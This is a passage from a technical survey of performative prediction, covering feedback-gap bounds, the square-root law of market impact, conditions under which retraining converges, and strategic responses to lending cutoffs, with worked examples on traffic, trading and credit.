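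An evaluator who does not know when people will act can use the largest κ for every history. Here, multiplying it by the average action gives a bound of 1 × 5 = 5 minutes. This bound holds whichever mornings drivers choose to reroute, but it is loose if nearly all the rerouting happens on quiet mornings.

### Complex models and large footprints

The right-hand side of the bound depends on the predictor only through the action it leads to, so the model's number of parameters and the method that produced it don't matter separately. Schmitt emphasizes this because researchers in financial forecasting have argued for some time about whether complex models predict returns better than simple ones. He treats a model's complexity as separate from the size of its deployment. A simple rule can have a large feedback gap if it controls enough capital or traffic, while a huge neural network that manages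 a small account may barely move the market, so its historical test may be a good guide.

Schmitt notes that a high-capacity model may trade more aggressively, or may coordinate unintentionally with other models trained on similar data. More aggressive trading increases π(H), so the bound accounts for it. Unintended coordination is harder to deal with because, if other funds' models produce the same orders on the same days, the bound covers the effect of those orders only if the evaluator includes them in the action.

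How far a model moves the data also depends on who deploys it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power P as the largest average distance by which the firm could move its participants' data, over all the predictors it might deploy. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition reduces it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because people who dislike one firm's predictor can switch to the other.

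### Whether the better model in the test stays better

Developers often test models to choose between them, so the order of the scores matters as well as their values. Suppose model A has a passive error of 6 minutes and model B has one of 7, and each would have a feedback gap of at most 1.5 minutes. After deployment, A's error lies between 4.5 and 7.5 minutes and B's between 5.5 and 8.5. The ranges overlap, so developers can't tell from the test which model will be better in use.

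The ranking of two predictors can reverse in ordinary cases. Suppose A always forecasts travel times 6 minutes too low and B always forecasts them 7 minutes too high, and either forecast would draw an extra 5% of drivers onto the road, adding 1.5 minutes to each trip. A's error grows to 7.5 minutes, while B's falls to 5.5 because its forecasts were too high and travel times rose.

The ranking is certain to hold if the difference in passive loss exceeds the sum of the two limits on the gap. Here the difference is only 1 minute and the sum is 3, so a full launch might reverse the ranking. The developers could look for a better model or limit the footprint with a smaller launch. If each model rerouted fewer than about 1.67% of drivers on average, the two limits would add up to less than 1 minute, and A would certainly remain better.

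Schmitt works out a case in which the ranking does reverse. It is an exact calculation for an invented market, and the paper contains no experiments with real data. A signal H, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, forecasts a return. If nobody trades on it, the return is H plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An accurate predictor forecasts H, and a cautious one forecasts only 0.25H. Traders then act on whichever forecast is in use, with an action equal to α times the forecast, where α measures how heavily they adopt it. Their trades reduce the return by 1.35 times the action. Schmitt's formulas give these expected squared errors:

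| Adoption α | Accurate predictor | Cautious predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 4/9 (about 0.44) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The accurate predictor gets worse with adoption because the trades it causes reduce the return it forecast. The cautious predictor improves because its forecasts were too small, and the trades shrink the actual returns towards them. Each predictor's deployment changes the market differently, so the two columns measure accuracy on different returns. Schmitt considers this the right comparison, because a firm that deploys one model will never see the returns that the other would have produced.

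The small-feedback bound applies to absolute error in this market, with L = 1 and κ exactly 1.35, but not to the squared errors in the table, because squared error has no finite L when returns are normally distributed. The passive absolute errors are about 0.40 for the accurate predictor and 0.72 for the cautious one, and the limits on their gaps are 1.08α and 0.27α. These limits guarantee that the accurate predictor stays ahead until α reaches about 0.24. It actually stays ahead until α reaches 0.44, the same reversal point as for squared error.

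Hardt and colleagues prove that if a developer chooses the candidate model with the lowest loss on past data, that model's deployed loss is at most 4·L·P above the best that any candidate could achieve. This result requires no assumption about slopes, because P limits the total movement. It also holds when the features move, provided that the loss is Lipschitz in the features and the outcome together.

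If the past data come from the passive distribution, a factor of 2 is enough, because deployment can raise the loss of the test's winner by at most L·P and lower any rival's loss by at most L·P. With L = 1 and P = 1.5 minutes, the winner's loss is within 3 minutes of the best, as in the comparison of A and B. The factor of 4 also covers data that the firm collected while using an earlier predictor. Those data may be up to 2P away from the data that a new predictor would produce.

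### Small orders in financial markets

The elasticity assumption requires a straight line through zero that lies above the true response to every possible action, and such a line may not exist in financial markets.

A fund that buys a stock tends to push its price up, and a fund that sells tends to push it down. Classical economic models made this price impact proportional to the size of the order, which would suit the assumption perfectly. Measurements mostly disagree. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole sequence a metaorder. According to the square-root law of market impact, a metaorder of Q shares moves the price on average by

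I = c · σ · √(Q/V),

where V is the number of shares that trade in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and c is a constant near 1. With c = 1 and a volatility of 2%, the law gives:

| Order, as a share of daily volume | Average price move | Price move per 1% of daily volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.063% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.63% |
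| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |

An order one hundredth the size has a tenth of the effect. W1 is never smaller than the change in the mean, so κ must be at least as large as the value in the last column. That value grows without limit as orders shrink, so no finite κ would work if the law held exactly for all sizes. Schmitt mentions the law when he discusses how to estimate feedback, but his bound keeps the linear form.

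The best evidence for the law comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used records identifying the trading account behind every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa fitted a curve in which impact grows as Q to the power δ, where δ = 1 gives a straight line and δ = 0.5 a square root. Over 2,299 sets of stock records, δ averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law, keeping the real timing of the orders, and again found an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The small shortfall from 0.5 and most of the scatter therefore seem to come from limited samples. The law also held for individual traders, with an average δ of 0.493 among 1,293 active traders.

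Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied trading in a single stock, Apple, from December 2024 to August 2025. The public feed does not identify traders, so he had to infer which trades belonged together. A square root fitted the average impacts far better than a straight line (R² of 0.95 against 0.20), and a free fit gave δ = 0.50. This is much weaker evidence than the Tokyo study. The 95% interval for δ runs from 0.32 to 0.66, and the averages cover only four size groups. The results still make a straight line through zero look unlikely for this stock.

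Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, describe the law as one of the most robust regularities in the study of markets, holding across types of asset, trading venues and periods. They add that trading speed hardly matters, since two metaorders of the same size have essentially the same impact even if one makes up 0.1% of the market's volume while it runs and the other makes up 1%. An evaluator can therefore measure the action by the total size of the order alone. Nobody has settled why the law holds. Bouchaud and colleagues examine a recent proposal that it follows from the unpredictability of price changes, and they favour an explanation based on the volumes that buyers and sellers must exchange.

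κ concerns what an order causes, so it matters why the square root appears. In *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, Bouchaud describes how it could appear without any causal effect. Suppose a trader can predict part of a stock's movement. Over a horizon T, prices typically move by an amount proportional to √T. If the trader buys a quantity proportional to T, the price rise will be proportional to the square root of the quantity bought, even if buying has no effect on the price. Bouchaud argues that the Tokyo data count against this account, because the law held for all kinds of traders, whether or not they had useful information. The argument is good, but it rests on comparing traders, and none of these studies assigned orders at random.

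The evidence for the square-root law is least clear for very small orders, where the law matters most to κ. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 8 million metaorders from institutional investors in US stocks. Impact was close to a square root for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but roughly linear below 0.1%. In the example above, the slope would level off at around 0.63% per 1% of volume, and an order of 0.01% would move the price by about 0.006% instead of 0.02%. Bouchaud, who co-wrote that study, now thinks the Tokyo data suggest that the square-root law holds even for single transactions. If he is right, the linear region is much smaller or may not exist.

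Even if a finite κ exists, it gives a loose bound for large orders. With κ = 0.63, the limit for an order of 10% of daily volume is 6.3%, ten times the average move under the law. Taking κ from larger orders would make the limit too low for small ones. A fund that measured a slope of 0.2 from orders of 1% would expect an order of 0.01% to move the price by 0.002%, a tenth of what the law predicts. The error would be worse if the fund already traded 1% of volume and measured only the effect of trading slightly more, because the curve is flatter there and the slope would be about 0.1. Bouchaud points out that traders who assume linear impact when impact actually follows a square-root law will trade too much on weak signals and lose money after costs.

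### Using a curve instead of a slope

Nothing in the first three lines of the derivation requires a linear response. Suppose that, for each history,

W1(P(Y | H, a), P(Y | H, 0)) ≤ g_H(‖a‖),

where g_H is any function that limits the shift for an action of a given size. The same argument then gives

|Γ(f)| ≤ L · E[g_H(‖π(H)‖)].

Schmitt's bound is the special case in which g_H is the straight line κ(H)·‖a‖.

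For example, a fund might forecast a stock's price change over the day, with the absolute error in percentage points as the loss. It trades 1% of the day's volume on half of all days and 0.01% on the other half. If an order shifts the whole distribution of price changes by the amount in the square-root law, g is 0.2 on the first kind of day and 0.02 on the second, so the gap is at most their average, 0.11 percentage points. A straight line steep enough for both kinds of day has κ = 2 and gives a limit of 1.01 percentage points, about nine times as large.

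The square-root law alone does not supply g, because it describes the average price move, and W1 can be larger than that if an order also makes the price more volatile. The law also averages over many occasions, while g_H has to hold after each history. The constant c varies from stock to stock, and Sato and Kanazawa leave open what determines it. An evaluator who uses the law to choose g therefore needs to set it somewhat above the law's prediction.

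A straight line can still be used if it starts above zero. In the example, a line that starts at 0.1 percentage points and rises by 0.1 for every 1% of daily volume touches the square-root curve at 1% and lies above it at every other order size. The fund trades 0.505% of volume on average, so the limit is about 0.15 percentage points. This is somewhat looser than 0.11, but it requires only the average order size and still works however small the orders become.

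The shape of the curve also determines whether it is safe to use the average action to calculate the limit. A square root flattens as it rises, so if the same curve applies after every history, putting the average order into it gives a limit at least as large as the average of the individual limits. If the curve steepens instead, using the average gives a limit that is too small. Suppose that rerouting 1% of drivers onto a nearly full road adds 0.03 minutes to each trip, and that the delay grows with the square of the share, so that 10% adds 3 minutes. If 10% reroute on half of all mornings and nobody does on the rest, the average shift is 1.5 minutes, but the curve gives only 0.75 minutes at the average share of 5%. Extrapolating from a pilot launch that rerouted 1% of drivers would underestimate the delay even more. Its slope of 0.03 minutes per 1% implies a delay of 0.3 minutes when 10%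 reroute, one tenth of the actual delay.

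## Sensitivity to the model's parameters or predictions

Using the elasticity constant κ requires measuring the action, which is often hard. A bank that launches a credit model can't easily tell which applicants paid off a card because of it. But the bank does know the model's parameters, written together as θ, which are usually numbers such as the weights on income and debt. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) assumed that the change in θ limits how much the data shifts. Their assumption is older than Schmitt's, and it gives results about retraining that κ alone does not.

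### A limit for every pair of models

Let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes once the model with parameters θ is in use. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models θ and θ′, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. They also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever somebody deploys it.

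The elasticity assumption only bounds how far each action shifts the distribution relative to doing nothing. Two predictors that lead to actions a and a′ could therefore produce distributions as far apart as κ(‖a‖ + ‖a′‖), even if the actions are almost identical. ε-sensitivity rules this out because it requires similar models to produce similar data.

In the simplest case, the outcome is normally distributed with mean m + εθ and a fixed standard deviation. Changing θ to θ′ shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the W1 distance between the old and new distributions equals the change in the mean, which is exactly ε|θ − θ′|.

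The model's parameters can shift the outcome's standard deviation as well as its mean. Let the parameters be (μ, σ) and the outcome be ε₁μ + ε₂σZ, where Z is standard normal. Using the same Z for parameters (μ, σ) and (μ′, σ′) gives a coupling whose root-mean-square distance is √(ε₁²(μ − μ′)² + ε₂²(σ − σ′)²). W1 is no larger than this distance, so the distribution is ε-sensitive with ε equal to the larger of |ε₁| and |ε₂|.

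On road A, let θ be the published forecast in minutes. Suppose the average trip takes 90 − 0.5θ minutes, because a lower forecast attracts more drivers. Half of all trips are 4 minutes shorter than average and half are 4 minutes longer. A forecast of 52 gives trips of 60 or 68 minutes, as before. Here ε is 0.5. A forecast of 76 would attract no extra drivers and leave trips at their passive 48 or 56 minutes. With absolute error as the loss, the feedback gap for a forecast of 52 is at most 1 × 0.5 × (76 − 52) = 12 minutes, the same limit as the one calculated from κ.

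### Separating a better model from shifted data

When developers replace θ with θ′, the deployed loss changes for two reasons: the new model makes different forecasts, and people respond to it differently. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a record z of features and outcome. Adding and subtracting one term separates the two effects:

E_D(θ′)[ℓ(z; θ′)] − E_D(θ)[ℓ(z; θ)]

= (E_D(θ′)[ℓ(z; θ′)] − E_D(θ′)[ℓ(z; θ)]) + (E_D(θ′)[ℓ(z; θ)] − E_D(θ)[ℓ(z; θ)]).

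The first bracket compares two models on the same data. If the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit of change in the parameters, this bracket is at most L_θ · ‖θ′ − θ‖. The second bracket keeps the model fixed and shifts the data, so by duality it is at most L · ε · ‖θ′ − θ‖.

Suppose the app raises its forecast for road A from 52 to 56 minutes:

| Average error in minutes | Forecast of 52 | Forecast of 56 |
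| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips of 60 or 68 (the app publishes 52) | 12 | 8 |
| Trips of 58 or 66 (the app publishes 56) | 10 | 6 |

The deployed loss falls by 6 minutes, from 12 to 6. The better forecast accounts for 4 of them, and the other 2 come from the higher forecast attracting fewer drivers. Both brackets reach their limits here, since L_θ = 1 gives 4 and L · ε = 0.5 gives 2. Developers who compared the two forecasts only on the existing records would see the improvement of 4 minutes but miss the other 2.

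### Stable and optimal models

If deploying a model changes the data, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so developers who retrain on those data get the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the forecast pulls the coin in its own direction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, their formulas give:

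| Model | θ | Forecast of heads if X = 1 | True probability | Deployed squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best if forecasts had no effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are correct once people have acted on them. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but they score better because they make the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

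Stability doesn't imply accuracy either. If deploying any model turned every outcome into a fair coin toss, a constant forecast of 50% would be stable, but its squared loss of 0.25 could be far above the loss in the test.

Developers can check stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying an optimal model is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other candidate would do on the data that would result from deploying it. The deployed loss can also be concave in θ even if the ordinary loss is convex, so a search that always moves downhill may miss the best model.

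### When retraining settles down

Many organisations respond to shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit the best model to those data and deploy it. Whether repeating these steps converges depends on ε and on two properties of the loss as a function of the parameters.

The loss is strongly convex with constant γ if, as a function of the model's parameters θ, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ². Moving θ a distance d from its best value then raises the expected loss by at least γd²/2. The loss is smooth with constant β if its slope in θ changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or in θ.

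Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/β. If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd in W1. By duality, switching from one dataset to the other changes the average slope of the loss by at most βεd. The slope was zero at the old minimum, so its size there is now at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the new minimum lies within βεd/γ of the old one. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that factor is below 1.

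Squared loss, (y − θ)², has γ = β = 2, so the threshold is ε = 1. On road A, retraining on squared loss means publishing the latest average trip time as the next forecast. The table compares the original response with two stronger ones, all of which have a stable forecast of 60 minutes:

| Average trip after forecast θ | ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
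| 90 − 0.5θ | 0.5 | 52 | 64 | 58 | 61 |
| 120 − θ | 1 | 52 | 68 | 52 | 68 |
| 150 − 1.5θ | 1.5 | 52 | 72 | 42 | 87 |

The forecasts approach 60 only when the response is weakest. At ε = 1 they alternate forever, and at ε = 1.5 each forecast is further from 60 than the one before.

In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, again with squared loss, a model that forecasts θ always produces the outcome 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, the outcome is always 1 higher than the forecast (a forecast of 5 produces 6), so no stable model exists. Above ε = 1, a stable model exists, but retraining from any other starting point diverges.

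Strong convexity matters as much as a small ε. Suppose the loss is βyθ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. For a fixed y, this loss is linear in θ, so the best θ is always −1 or 1. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, and retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, however small.

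Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this speed is the best the assumptions can guarantee. For some problems that meet them, each round only reduces the distance to the stable model to εβ/γ times its previous value.

The results above assume unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to within a distance δ of the stable model if ε < γ/(2β), half the original threshold. The sample size they prove sufficient grows like 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of values in each record. For ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies that sample size by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Developers may need far less data in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

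### How far the stable model is from the optimal one

Retraining finds a stable model, while developers would usually prefer the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data. The proof is short. Let d be the distance between the two models.

1. On the stable model's own data, θ_S is the best model. By strong convexity, θ_O does worse there by at least γd²/2.
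2. The deployed loss of θ_O is no higher than that of θ_S.
3. Together, these two facts mean that the loss of θ_O is at least γd²/2 higher on the stable model's data than on its own data.
4. Step 3 compares the same model on two distributions, so duality limits the difference to Lεd.

Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the result.

In the coin example, γ is 2, and L is 2 if θ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the limit is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. The same paper uses this limit to derive one on the extra deployed loss, 2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ. For the coin, with L_θ = 3, the limit on the extra loss is 1.36. This is useless here, because the actual difference is about 0.004 and a constant forecast of 50% has a loss of only 0.25. The formula does show that the stable model approaches the optimal one as ε shrinks.

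The theorem also needs a loss that is Lipschitz in the data and strongly convex in the parameters, but common losses tend to have only one of these properties. Absolute error is not strongly convex, while squared loss is strongly convex but has no finite Lipschitz constant L on an unbounded range.

### A simulation with credit records

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 real credit records, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and simulated how applicants would react. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, forecast each person's risk of default. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they held. Each applicant weighed a lower forecast against a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Under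 these assumptions, everyone shifted those features by −ε times the model's weights on them, which made the data ε-sensitive by construction. The simulation did not change who defaulted.

The researchers scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. At ε = 100, a weight of 0.01 on a feature makes every applicant change that feature by one standard deviation. The loss included a penalty on large weights, which gave γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the threshold γ/β was at most 0.027, and only ε = 0.01 was below it.

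Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a smaller version with two features, it converged at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100. Since 25 is more than 900 times the threshold in the main simulation, the theorem's condition was much stricter than this problem required. This is partly because γ included only the curvature from the penalty, while the log loss adds its own curvature when the records vary. The simulation provides little evidence about how real applicants respond, because the researchers chose the simulated response.

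### Why distance between parameters is a poor unit

Drivers respond to the travel time on the screen and never see the parameters of the model that produced it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the usual formulation, two models that make identical forecasts may still lead to different data. They consider this unrealistic for most applications, though it makes some of the theory easier.

A tiny neural network could forecast a delay as a · max(0, w · x), where x is yesterday's delay. The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same forecast for every x, yet they are about 9 units apart. That distance alone doesn't violate a limit on how much outcomes shift, because identical forecasts produce a shift of zero.

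The same change in forecasts can require a large or small change in the weights. To double every forecast, developers starting from (1, 1) can raise a from 1 to 2, a distance of 1. Starting from (10, 0.1), they only need to raise a from 0.1 to 0.2, a distance of 0.1. Drivers see the same change in both cases and respond in the same way, but ε must be ten times as large to cover the second case as the first, and a thousand times as large when w = 1,000. Unless developers restrict the weights, no finite ε covers every setting of this network, even if drivers respond only mildly.

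The loss is also not strongly convex in this network's weights. Suppose the weights (1, 1) fit the data best. Then (10, 0.1) fits equally well, because both pairs multiply yesterday's delay by 1. A strongly convex loss would be lower still at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), but the midpoint multiplies the delay by about 3 and fits worse. So the retraining theorem doesn't apply to this network, let alone to a large one.

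A plain change of units is less serious. If the app stores road A's forecast in hours, ε rises from 0.5 to 30, though the forecasts and the retraining are the same. Suppose β measures only how the slope of the loss responds to the data, which is all the proof uses. Then the threshold γ/β also rises, from 1 to 60, so εβ/γ is still 0.5. With the original definition of β, which also covers changes in θ, the threshold would stay at 1 and the theorem would wrongly seem not to apply.

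### Measuring the change in forecasts

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures the distance between two predictors by their forecasts instead of their parameters. For predictors f and f′, ‖f − f′‖ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts over the records from before any deployment. If f forecasts 52 minutes for a record and f′ forecasts 56, they differ by 4 minutes on that record, whatever networks produced the forecasts.

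They also replaced W1 with the chi-squared distance. If p and p′ are the densities of the data under the two predictors, the distance is

χ² = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))² / p(z) dz,

and their assumption is χ² ≤ ε · ‖f − f′‖². Both sides are squared quantities, so this ε isn't comparable with the earlier one.

In exchange, the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters. It only has to be strongly convex in the forecast, with constant γ, and its slope in the forecast must never exceed some number M. Squared loss meets both conditions when forecasts and outcomes are bounded, even if a neural network makes the forecasts. A further constant C limits how much deployment can change the average squared difference between two predictors' forecasts. Retraining then converges if

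√(Cε) · M/γ < 1,

provided that any average of two available predictors is also available. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy that proviso. For squared loss and a network that can approximate the best predictor closely, the factor doubles, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictor.

The chi-squared distance is infinite if one predictor leads to outcomes that never occur under the other. On road A, trips take 60 or 68 minutes under one predictor and 58 or 66 under the other, so χ² is infinite although W1 is only 2 minutes. If trip times were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the same 2-minute shift would give a χ² of about 0.28.

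Mofakhami and colleagues show that they could not simply have kept W1. In their example, the predictor multiplies a feature by s/ε, where s lies between 1 and 3, and after deployment everyone's feature equals εs. The loss is lowest at a prediction of 3.75, so retraining picks a new s whose product with the old s is 3.75. Starting from 1.5, s alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. A small ε doesn't help, because the features move less but the predictor becomes proportionally steeper. W1 doesn't account for this steepness, and the same problem came up earlier with the predictor's own Lipschitz constant.

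In the resample-if-rejected model of people's response, a lender rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk, between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with new features drawn from the original population. With half the squared error as the loss, the convergence factor is (1 − δ)/δ, or 2(1 − δ)/δ for neural networks. The guarantee requires a factor below 1, so for networks δ must be above about 0.67.

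The researchers tested this on the same credit dataset with a small two-layer network, redrawing only the easily changed features. They tried δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the results for 0.7 and 0.9 matched the convergence that the theorem guarantees. But δ is also the lowest possible chance of rejection, so at δ = 0.7 the lender rejects at least 70% of even the safest applicants. The theorem covers this lender because its forecasts have little influence, moving an applicant's chance of rejection only between 70% and 100%.

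Khorsandi and colleagues removed the constant C by averaging the differences between forecasts over the deployed data instead of the original data. Convergence then requires √ε · M/γ < 1, and they prove that no weaker condition guarantees it for ordinary retraining.

Developers can get past this limit by training on an equal mixture of the last two datasets. If C is close to 1, retraining then converges as long as √ε · M/γ is below 2/√3, about 1.155. Averaging over more than two datasets has not given a better threshold so far.

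Averaging recent datasets works well against oscillation. On the road where trips average 120 − θ minutes, ordinary retraining alternated between forecasts of 52 and 68. Retraining on the average of the last two datasets gives forecasts of 52, 68, 60, 56, 62, 61 and 58.5, which settle towards 60. Averaging cannot help where the outcome is always 1 + θ, because no stable model exists.

People may respond to decisions rather than to the forecasts behind them. Mofakhami and colleagues remark that people often see only the decision or action that follows from a forecast, but they leave sensitivity to decisions for future work. Schmitt's κ is an assumption about that sensitivity. The assumption matters most when a small change in a forecast flips a decision, as with a loan cutoff that applicants try to reach.

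### Bounded losses and differences in error

*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) does not require the loss to be convex. It assumes either W1 sensitivity with a Lipschitz loss, or total variation sensitivity with a loss whose absolute value is at most ℓ_max. For two models a distance d apart, the shift in the data then changes the loss by at most Lεd in the first case and 2ℓ_maxεd in the second, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the sensitivity.

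In their setting, the developer deploys a model, draws data from the population's response, takes one small step down the slope of the loss and deploys again. Their theorem has no threshold on ε, but its guarantee is weaker. The process reaches models whose loss has a nearly flat average slope on the data drawn in response to them, and such a model need not be the best one for those data. The limit on the remaining slope grows with ε and with the noise in each step. Without noise, the squared slope is at most 4L²ε² with a Lipschitz loss. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as ε grows, and if the slope could never exceed some number G anyway, it adds no information once ε reaches G/(2L).

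In a simulation with 800 artificial records, the remaining slope levelled off at a higher value when ε was larger, as the theorem suggests. With a 3,421-parameter neural network trained to detect spam, raising the strength of the spammers' response from 0 to 100 made little difference, which Li and Wai suspect is due to how they modelled that response. They still measure the change in the model by its parameters, so rescaling the network changes their ε too.

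*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) defines sensitivity by errors instead of by a general distance between distributions. It uses a classifier trained to separate two groups by a wide margin. The loss is half the squared norm of the parameters plus a weight λ times the average error, counting only records that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. The sensitivity ε bounds how much an error term computed on those records can differ between the data from two deployed models, per unit of distance between the models' parameters. Shifts that don't change this error term don't affect ε. This is close to measuring W1 between distributions of the loss.

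Retraining converges if ελ < 1. Developers choose λ, so they can satisfy this condition for any finite ε that doesn't grow as λ shrinks. But a smaller λ makes the model learn less from its data. As λ approaches zero, the best parameters also approach zero, and the model becomes stable because it ignores its data. The penalty in the credit simulation works the same way, since a larger penalty raises γ. In both cases, developers can make retraining converge without making the forecasts good.

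The definition is also hard to apply before launch. Its error term depends on the models that developers would get by retraining on each of the two datasets, so they would need both datasets first.

| Source | Change in the predictor | Shift in the data | Assumed of the loss | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Distance between parameters | W1 | Strongly convex in the parameters, smooth | Retraining converges if εβ/γ < 1 |
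| Mofakhami and colleagues | Difference between forecasts, over the original data | Chi-squared | Strongly convex in the forecast, bounded slope | Retraining converges if √(Cε)M/γ < 1 |
| Khorsandi and colleagues | Difference between forecasts, over the deployed data | Chi-squared | The same | Retraining converges if √εM/γ < 1 |
| Li and Wai | Distance between parameters | W1 or total variation | Smooth, and Lipschitz in the data or bounded | Small steps reach a nearly flat slope, with an error that grows with ε |
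| Zhong and colleagues | Distance between parameters | Difference in an error term | Margin loss with a penalty on large parameters | Retraining converges if ελ < 1 |

Sensitivity to forecasts has a practical advantage for limiting the feedback gap, because developers can run an old and a new predictor on the same past records and calculate how much their forecasts differ before anyone sees the new ones. They still have to know ε, and converting chi-squared distance into W1 can loosen the bound considerably. Mofakhami and colleagues cite the inequality W1 ≤ (width/2) · √χ², where the width is the largest possible distance between two outcomes. If trips take between 20 and 100 minutes, the 2-minute shift with χ² of about 0.28 gives a bound of about 21 minutes. Sensitivity to forecasts measured directly in W1 would give 2 minutes. The example of the steep predictor shows that the W1 version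 can't be used to prove that retraining converges, but it can still bound the loss of a fixed predictor when only the outcomes move.

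## People who respond to a decision rule

In the credit simulation, the researchers chose ε. A real lender can't choose it, but may be able to work it out from what applicants gain by responding. If the lender accepts everyone whose score reaches a cutoff, an applicant just below the cutoff can get a loan by raising their score slightly, while one already above it gains nothing by doing so. Researchers call the study of such situations strategic classification.

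Hard cutoffs are common. *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation* (García and Garriga, 2026) examined 30 million US home loan applications and found that the denial rate jumps by 7.5 percentage points where debt payments reach 50% of income. The jump appears with underwriting software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but not with software from its rival Freddie Mac.

### Deriving ε from costs and benefits

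In the standard model, people know the rule and respond by choosing the features that give them the largest benefit after costs, called their best response. If the cost grows with the distance moved, the best response is either to stay put or to move exactly to the cutoff. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that people within a fixed distance below the cutoff move up to it, and everyone else stays.

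Let scores be uniform on [0, 1], let acceptance be worth 1, and let each unit of movement cost c. The reach is then r = 1/c. With c = 5, r is 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.60 attracts everyone who scores between 0.40 and 0.60. If the lender raises the cutoff to 0.61, three groups respond differently than before:

| Original score | Response to a cutoff of 0.60 | Response to a cutoff of 0.61 | Share × average distance between responses |
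| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 to 0.41 | Move to 0.60 | Give up and stay | 0.01 × 0.195 = 0.00195 |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Move to 0.60 | Move to 0.61 | 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019 |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | Stay | Move to 0.61 | 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 |
| Total | | | 0.0039 |

The area between the two cumulative distribution functions is also 0.0039, so W1 is 0.0039. For any increase δ up to r, the same calculation gives a W1 of 2rδ − δ², so ε is 2r, or 0.4. About half of the movement comes from the 1% of applicants who give up, because each of them falls back by almost the full reach.

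For other smooth distributions of scores, W1 grows by about

r · p(θ − r) + (share of people within reach of θ)

per unit of change in the cutoff θ, where p is the density of scores. If the density never exceeds M, this is at most 2rM. So ε grows when more people score near the cutoff or near the edge of its reach, and halving the cost of gaming doubles the limit. A very low cutoff is an exception. At 0.1, everyone below can afford to move, so nobody gives up when the cutoff rises slightly, and ε is only about 0.1.

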